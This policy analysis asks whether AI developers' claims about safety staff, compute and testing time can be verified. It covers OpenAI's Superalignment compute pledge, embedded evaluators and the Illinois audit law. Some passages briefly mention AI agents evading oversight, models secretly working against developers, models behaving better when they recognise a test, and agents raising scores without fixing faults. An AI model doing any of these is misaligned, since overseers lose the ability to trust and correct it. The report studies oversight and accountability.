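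It was also unclear which work counted towards the 20%. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the compute was not reserved for the Superalignment team. But it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, so ordinary product safety probably did not count.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never came close to 20%. It got its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company revised every quarter. When the researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

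The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. OpenAI has never given FLI a figure for its safety staff, and the number 25 became public only as the team was closing.

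A New Yorker article later reported, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do less work in an hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate how much computing the team could do.

If that figure is right, OpenAI fell short of both the 20% and the 5% schedules. It could still claim to be following the third, which gives it until July 2027 to provide most of the compute. That reading is hard to take seriously, because OpenAI closed the team in the first year. But because it is possible, the evidence that the team got very little compute is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke the literal pledge.

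### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), described the pledge as covering 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources". It did not mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so even careful readers had come to overestimate the promise.

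OpenAI replied that it was keeping its commitment. It said it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured, over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so that question no longer applied. NDTV reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted on X that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company.

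| Statement | 20% of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Over four years |
| Reply to the senators, 2024 | Compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Over several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | No period given |

OpenAI had some basis for saying that the pledge was never for one team, because in 2023 it had expected other teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment, whereas "safety efforts" could also include the work on ChatGPT that the announcement had treated as separate. If 1,500 of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example were already being used for that ChatGPT work in July 2023, OpenAI would need to add only 500 to reach 20%.

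OpenAI also did not rebut the sources' central claim in its reply. It disagreed about whom the pledge was for but gave no different figure for how much compute the Superalignment team had received.

The 20% that OpenAI reported in August 2026 as the extra compute needed for monitoring is unrelated to the pledge. Constantin reported that it applies only to the work the new system covers, so if the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5% to the total. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those decisions may have set OpenAI back more than the monitoring did, but they don't show how much compute it gives to safety research. About seven months of the pledge's four years remain, and readers still cannot work out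 how much of the 2023 allocation the company has used.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and testing groups had recently had only days to evaluate its models. GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests before its release in 2023. Tests of newer models sometimes lasted less than a week, which a current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

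Employees had made similar complaints a year earlier. In an August 2024 letter to OpenAI, Republican senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post article in which several employees said the company had "squeezed" safety procedures to launch GPT-4o.

According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI defended the shorter tests by pointing to automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. If software can run overnight what once took a team two weeks, a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests. Some of the six months spent testing GPT-4 may also have gone into inventing tests that evaluators could reuse on o3, the model at the centre of the 2025 report.

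Automation is a weaker answer to the complaint that OpenAI skipped certain tests. The company had promised to check whether specially trained versions of its models could help with misuse such as developing biological weapons. This work is slow and requires custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. Readers could partly confirm this from OpenAI's public safety report on o3-mini, which gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o on one biological task but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods.

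### What outside evaluators have reported

METR tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before their release. It said it did this "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that the models would probably score higher if testers put in more effort, so METR's results were closer to a minimum for what the models could do than to a full measurement. "Relatively short" doesn't give a number of days, but the description came from a named organisation with first-hand knowledge and fits what the anonymous sources had said.

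More exact figures have appeared since, mostly from a new kind of assessment. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a trial: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some published their own terms.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have six weeks of access from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the tests the company uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Six weeks would normally include 30 working days, but these run over Christmas and New Year. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly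 work against their developers, will send six people for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 500 person-days.

| What was tested | Evaluator | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI and others | Six months | Financial Times report |
| o3 | OpenAI staff and testing groups | Days | People who spoke to the Financial Times |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | "Relatively short" | METR |
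| GPT-5.5 | The outside evaluator with the longest access | More than two weeks | OpenAI, in FLI's survey |
| OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce | Six weeks, from December 2026 | Transluce |
| Alignment during training, testing and internal use | Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Apollo Research |

The last two rows of the table describe studies of OpenAI's methods and several of its models, while the others describe tests of particular models. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's testing times have risen from days to months. OpenAI could give Apollo Research four months and still give another team only five days to test its next release. A fair comparison with the EU Code's example of 20 business days would need the dates for that release.

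### Why testing time is easier to check than compute

When a company gives an outside team access to a model, both sides have a record of it. The evaluator has the email with the login details, the times of its first and last requests to the model, and its staff's timesheets. If OpenAI claimed that a team had 20 days when it had eight, the team would immediately know the claim was false.

Nobody outside the company has an equivalent record of safety compute. Members of the Superalignment team knew which chip requests managers had refused, but they may not have known the company's total compute. A cloud provider might know the total but not which jobs were for safety. Calculating safety's share requires the total, the amount used for safety, and a rule for deciding which jobs count as safety, and OpenAI had given its own team no clear rule.

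Two of OpenAI's promises show the difference. The public took about ten months to learn that the Superalignment team was not getting its promised compute, and learned it only through anonymous sources. The promise of employee-level access became questionable as soon as the first evaluator described its terms. Transluce wrote on 13 November that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and five days later NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the trial with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the trial and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the trial falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the trial as meeting a different set of commitments, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's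 pledge.

However, evaluators are not always free to publish what they know. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, as METR disclosed at the top. An evaluator that had only three days to test a model might need the company's permission to say so, even if it had emails proving it.

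### What the dates leave out

Outside evaluators can report only on their own testing. A team given one week with a model cannot tell whether the company's internal testers had two months or two days. The 2025 reports were valuable partly because they covered OpenAI's staff as well as outsiders.

The model may also change after the test. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators often receive one of these instead of the final model. Fifteen days of testing might therefore include ten on an early checkpoint and only five on the version that customers will use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that they were almost identical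 to the final models. An outside team could check OpenAI's claim by running the same tests on both versions.

There is still a good reason to start testing early. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the attack did involve unreleased models. Thirty days of testing just before release may therefore be less useful than ten days spread over all of training.

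The quality of access can matter as much as its length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. With the raw reasoning, testers may discover in an afternoon that a model behaved better because it recognised a test, which they could miss in a month if they saw only its final answers.

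Transluce's terms show how many limits a figure such as six weeks can leave out. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will still publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will learn more about the quality of access from the list of refusals than from the number of weeks.

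### Leaks, evaluators and companies as witnesses

Only OpenAI's managers could know all the relevant figures, but they also have the strongest reasons to present them favourably. Their statements are most useful when specific enough for someone else to contradict. The claim that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models is testable, while Heidecke's "good balance" is an opinion that no record could disprove. A company's account also deserves less weight when the company changes its terms under questioning, as OpenAI did with its compute pledge in 2024.

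Leaks can reveal facts a company would not volunteer, including some about internal teams that no evaluator sees. But the sources may have grievances. The Superalignment researchers had just lost their team, and they had wanted more compute, which researchers nearly always want. The six sources had also worked together and may have been repeating what one manager told them, so they should not be counted as six independent witnesses. The Financial Times's eight sources may be more independent if they included both employees and outside testers.

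Other details make Kahn's account more credible. Leike had complained about compute under his own name. All six sources said the team received far less than 20%, but five said its problems worsened after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, while the sixth said it had struggled from the start. People coordinating a false story would probably have settled on one version. The sources also took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms.

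That risk probably kept other people silent, including some who might have confirmed or corrected the account. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but it would do little to protect an engineer who told a reporter how many chips a team has.

Evaluators usually know less than employees, but they can put their names to what they publish. They are mainly tempted to be polite, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite them again. A complaint from METR about short testing time is therefore more persuasive than praise from METR would be. Payment from the company can add to the pressure. Transluce is taking no payment for its trial, though OpenAI will cover its compute costs. Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

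The new agreements also limit what embedded evaluators can report about safety resources. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo Research over lunch that only three people review the alerts from a monitoring system. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from staff schedules. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The public might then learn that OpenAI did not answer a question about staffing, but not how many people review the alerts.

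## Could self-reported figures be verified?

Outsiders could check most figures about safety resources if companies defined what they were counting and opened their records, but companies do not routinely do either. Frontier developers have no shared definition of safety work, and no law now in force in the United States requires them to hire an outside auditor to check such figures. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but auditors will check each company against its own safety framework, which may contain no figures.

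### Five conditions for a checkable figure

A checkable figure needs a definition of what counts, which the company fixes before it sees the total. It also needs records made at the time of the work, because people who reconstruct a year from memory tend to remember what suits them. The checker needs access to those records, the competence to question them, and enough independence to report an unwelcome answer. Finally, a misstatement must have consequences for the company.

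An excellent auditor with perfect logs could not have determined whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge of 20% of its compute, because the pledge was not clearly defined. Even the team meant to receive the compute didn't know when it was due.

| Condition | Staff | Money | Compute | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | None shared by companies | None in accounting rules | Proposed, with fuzzy edges | Fairly simple: people, dates and model version |
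| Records made at the time | Payroll, plus timesheets if staff keep them | Invoices and ledgers | Job logs | Login and request logs |
| Access for a checker | Rare | Financial auditors see the totals | Anthropic has promised some | Outside evaluators have their own records |
| Competent, independent checker | Auditor helped by a safety specialist | Accountant helped by a safety specialist | Engineer who can read the logs | Anyone who can compare two sets of dates |
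| Cost for misstatement | Possible state penalties | Possible state penalties and investor lawsuits | Possible state penalties | Possible state penalties, and evaluators may object |

State penalties come from laws such as California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Overall, testing time is the easiest figure to verify, at least for outside evaluators. Spending is very well documented, but nobody has agreed which spending counts as safety.

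### One company with four safety shares

A hypothetical company, Cedar, has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,500 are technical. Ninety people research severe risks from its models, 120 work on security, 150 moderate content and 40 work on policy, so 400 work on safety in the broadest sense.

| Who counts as safety staff | Compared with all 4,000 staff | Compared with 1,500 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 90 safety researchers | 2.25% | 6% |
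| 400, including security, moderation and policy | 10% | 26.7% |

Cedar can truthfully announce that its safety workforce is equal to 26.7% of its technical workforce, and a critic can truthfully reply that only 2.25% of its staff do safety research. The first figure is almost 12 times the second. Many readers would take Cedar's statement to mean that 26.7% of its technical staff work on safety, which is false because the 400 people in its safety workforce include moderators and policy staff who are not technical.

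Cedar could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the counts: 90 researchers, 120 security staff, 150 moderators, 40 policy staff and 4,000 people in total. Readers could then calculate whichever share they wanted and compare Cedar's 90 researchers with another company's without accidentally including moderators.

Separate counts also help with the objection that publishing figures encourages companies to relabel staff. That objection led the drafters of the EU Code to drop their target for research hours. If Cedar gave 30 moderators the title of safety researcher, a single percentage for research would rise from 2.25% to 3%, as though the company had hired researchers. Separate counts would show research rising by 30 and moderation falling by 30 in the same year, so readers could ask what those 30 people now do. Relabelled product engineers would be harder to spot because they come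 from outside the four categories, so a checker would still have to look at individual jobs.

### Work with two purposes

Thirty of Cedar's product engineers build a system that monitors AI agents. Customers pay for the system because it stops agents from deleting their files, but it also catches agents that try to evade oversight. Cedar could count none, half or all of these engineers as safety staff, which would bring its total for work on severe risks to 90, 105 or 120 people.

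One test is whether Cedar would still pay for the system if it did nothing about severe risks. If so, the work is product development. But only Cedar's managers know the answer, and a manager who wants the safety team to look larger can always answer no. Reporting 90 people who work only on safety and 30 whose work is shared would be simpler. A checker would need to confirm that the 30 have a real safety task, but not what fraction of an engineer's week it takes.

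AI agents that do safety research create a different problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

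If Cedar handed some of its research to agents like these and moved 30 of its 90 researchers to other work, its safety headcount would fall by a third, but it might still be doing more safety research than before. An outsider who saw only the headcount could wrongly conclude that Cedar was doing less.

Counting agents as staff would be worse. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that basis, 1,000 agents would count as 4,200 full-time employees, more than Cedar's whole workforce, even if most of the agents were repeating the same failed experiment. Cedar should report the compute its agents use for safety research and, separately, the number of people who direct them and check their results.

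The number of people working on safety will matter for some time, because the agents in the study worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Someone still has to look for problems that have no measure and notice when an agent has improved its score without fixing anything.

### What the records can prove

Payroll records are the obvious place to start checking a staff figure. They list who worked for Cedar, when, and usually in which department. A company would struggle to invent employees because the tax authorities have matching records. However, payroll records don't show what work each person did.

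Time records can fill that gap if staff complete them every week. A company that doesn't already use timesheets for its researchers may not want to start, and interviewing some of them is easier. A checker could choose 20 of Cedar's 90 safety researchers at random, speak to each alone and ask what they had worked on in the past month. If six had been making the product faster, the best estimate would be that 63 of the 90 were doing safety work. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80, but the checker would have good reason to look further.

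Interviews work only if people can answer honestly. Illinois's new law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some companies also have staff who would readily object to an inflated figure. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Anthropic has warned investors that many of its employees joined for its safety mission and that some could leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values.

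Compute logs are the natural evidence for the share of compute a company says it uses for safety. A checker can test whether the logs are complete by comparing their total chip-hours with cloud bills and the capacity of the company's own chips. If the logs recorded 80 million chip-hours and the bills showed 100 million, the company would have to explain the missing 20 million.

The labels on the jobs need more attention, but checking a sample can replace a review of every job. Suppose Cedar reports 6% of its research compute as safety work. An engineer examines 200 of the jobs labelled "safety", giving larger jobs a higher chance of selection because a few very large jobs may use most of the chip-hours. If 30 of the 200 turn out to be ordinary product work, about 15% of the compute labelled as safety was something else, and the real share is about 5.1%. Allowing for sampling error, it is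 probably between 4.8% and 5.4%.

Staff should label a job when they start it, and the log should keep the old label if anyone changes it. Otherwise, a company whose safety share is only 4% in December can go back through the year's jobs and relabel any that sound like safety work.

Outside evaluators can confirm how long they spent testing a model, but no outsider records how long a company's internal testers spent. The model's request logs would still show whether a team that reportedly tested it for 20 days used it on all 20 or only on the last four.

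The checker can see these records while the public sees only the total, which addresses companies' reasonable concern about trade secrets. Illinois takes roughly this approach. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, while the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules. A total in chip-hours may still be sensitive, because rivals could use it to estimate the company's computing power, but a percentage would reveal much less.

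### Safety spending in Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic's planned sale of shares has made its finances far more visible. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October, runs to more than 300 pages. Nolan reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

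None of these figures separates safety from the rest of the business. Readers now know that each percentage point represents 53 of the 5,300 staff, but they don't know how many staff work on safety.

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety. Under new rules for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed companies will have to break down such totals by type of cost, such as employee pay, but not by purpose.

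The filing may also present Anthropic's priorities differently from its other publications. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. If that is right, a company has a reason to make its safety spending look large in a blog post and small in a prospectus. A figure that appeared in both, defined the same way, would deserve more trust than a figure that appeared in only one.

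An audit of a company's accounts would not catch product research relabelled as safety work. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements contain any material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to influence investors. This covers total research spending. But if Cedar moved $100 million of product research into an internal budget called "safety", its total research spending would stay the same, so the accounts would still be correct and the auditor would have no reason to object.

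The auditor's opinion also normally excludes some material printed near the accounts, such as headcounts and descriptions of the business. Auditors usually give half-year results only a review, which is a lighter check than an audit.

A company could have its safety spending audited by defining it and reporting it in the notes to its annual accounts. The auditor would then have to test the figure along with the other notes. Investors could sue over a materially false figure in a prospectus, although the company might argue that its safety budget doesn't affect anyone's decision to buy shares.

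### How sure a checker needs to be

Auditors could check a safety figure at two main levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then concludes that nothing suggests the figure is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough evidence to conclude that the figure is right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is stronger but still not a guarantee.

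A checker giving limited assurance on Cedar's count of 90 researchers might compare it with the organisation chart and last year's figure, then ask the head of safety about any change. For reasonable assurance, the checker would match the 90 names to payroll, read project records, interview a sample of staff and test how Cedar decides who belongs in each category. The limited check might take a few days and would probably miss the six people working on product speed.

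With either level, readers still wouldn't know whether 90 people are enough. This is the strongest form of the complaint that disclosing resource figures rewards companies for spending rather than results. An auditor's signature could make the problem worse by giving readers more confidence in a number that has little to do with quality. For testing, it would be sensible to publish the hours alongside the test results and the faults found. If Cedar doubled its testing hours for two years and its testers found nothing new, readers would have good reason to ask whether the tests were useful.

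Other industries already have independent checks on non-financial figures. In the EU's emissions trading system, factories and power stations must report how much carbon dioxide they emit. A regulator first approves each operator's plan for what to measure and how. The operator keeps fuel and meter records through the year, and an accredited verifier examines them and normally visits the site. The verifier must reach reasonable assurance that the total contains no material error, with the threshold set at 5% of reported emissions for most plants and 2% for the largest. An operator that hands over too few permits for its emissions must pay €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered.

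The emissions system meets all five conditions, but its task is easier because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory, while an hour of safety research can be valuable or useless. It therefore shows how to check a reported figure but offers little help in deciding what that figure should be.

Social media offers a closer comparison. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must publish how many people they assign to content moderation in each official EU language and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the Act. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees the new Illinois law as part of the same trend towards outside verification. The moderation figures have faults. For example, someone who moderates in French and German may be counted twice, so adding up the languages can exaggerate the total. Even so, lawmakers already require large technology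 companies to publish the size of one kind of safety workforce, and the companies have not had to reveal any individual's work to comply.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) consider a similar check on frontier developers, in which an independent organisation would assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. For each practical choice, such as who should do the review, what information they should see and how much of the result to publish, they suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that they could also create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

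*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

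The difference in scope matters for resource figures. If Cedar announces in a blog post that it has 90 safety researchers but leaves the number out of its framework, a compliance review would not cover the figure, but an audit of the company's claims could. The level of assurance matters too. A basic audit might accept a staff list prepared by Cedar's managers, while an auditor guarding against deception would take the names directly from the payroll system.

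Current practice falls well short of both proposals. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. It also found that several leading companies' updated frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### New York drops its audit, Illinois requires one

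New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes. The Act therefore does not require developers to have an auditor confirm the figures they publish for their safety staff.

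Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

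The auditor's report must address whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, an analysis written before the governor signed the bill, adds that auditors must evaluate whether the company's internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase alone does not establish whether an auditor must give limited or reasonable assurance.

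How much an Illinois audit reveals about safety resources will depend mainly on what the company has written in its framework. If Cedar's framework promises at least 80 safety researchers, the auditor can count them. If it promises "appropriate staffing", the auditor can at least ask how Cedar decided what was appropriate and whether it recorded its reasons. If it doesn't mention staff, the auditor may have no staffing commitment to test.

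If a company makes specific promises about its work, an audit could still reveal understaffing indirectly, even if the company doesn't publish a headcount. For example, Cedar might promise in its framework that a person will review every urgent alert about its AI agents within 24 hours. If the auditor finds that 400 alerts have waited for a week and that three people review them, Cedar has broken its promise, and the auditor would probably have to explain why in the report.

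The public will see less than the auditor. A company has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving it. If the auditor considered Cedar's backlog a minor failure, the summary could leave it out and state that the company substantially complied.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These sums are small for a company with Anthropic's revenue. A critical audit report may worry executives more, because customers and investors could read the summary.

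The auditor's independence is another possible weakness. The auditor and the developer are barred from having a financial interest in each other, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must have appropriate experience. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the auditor is under pressure to please a client, as in financial auditing.

Licensing auditors might help, because an auditor that could lose its licence for approving false figures would have a stronger reason to check them. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told state officials to study a similar arrangement.

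Yearly audits also give companies time to prepare. Cedar could move 40 people into safety research in November and back to product work in February, after the auditor had counted them. The auditor could prevent this by asking for the 12-month average, but would need to visit more often to catch less obvious changes.

### Evaluators who stay in the building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies year-round. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

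*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal or other legislation on frontier AI. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, but a company can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement. The proposal would make working with them a legal duty for Anthropic and its competitors.

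Embedded evaluators would see how resources change from week to week, which even a good annual audit would not show. They might notice that Cedar's 40 extra researchers had arrived just before the audit, or that managers kept refusing the safety team's requests for chips. They could also ask people about their work while it was under way, whereas an auditor who arrives a year later has to rely much more on what staff wrote down.

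The evaluators would not automatically produce a staff or compute figure. Their main job under Amodei's September plan is to check safety practices, and a team of six could easily spend all its time examining the models. A law would have to require evaluators to confirm specific resource figures, or companies would have to ask them to.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. The comparison is helpful, but bank supervisors work for a public authority that can demand documents, and the bank cannot replace them with friendlier ones. Evaluators who work under a contract with an AI company have only the access and the freedom to publish that the contract gives them. OpenAI's terms for its own trial, for example, restrict what evaluators can report from conversations with staff. To give evaluators the same independence as bank supervisors,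 a law would need to guarantee their access and prevent companies from choosing or dismissing them at will.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a broader objection to Amodei's September plan, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares. A legal duty would answer part of this criticism, because elected legislators would set the rules, but not all of it if companies could still pick their own evaluators and decide which figures those evaluators saw.
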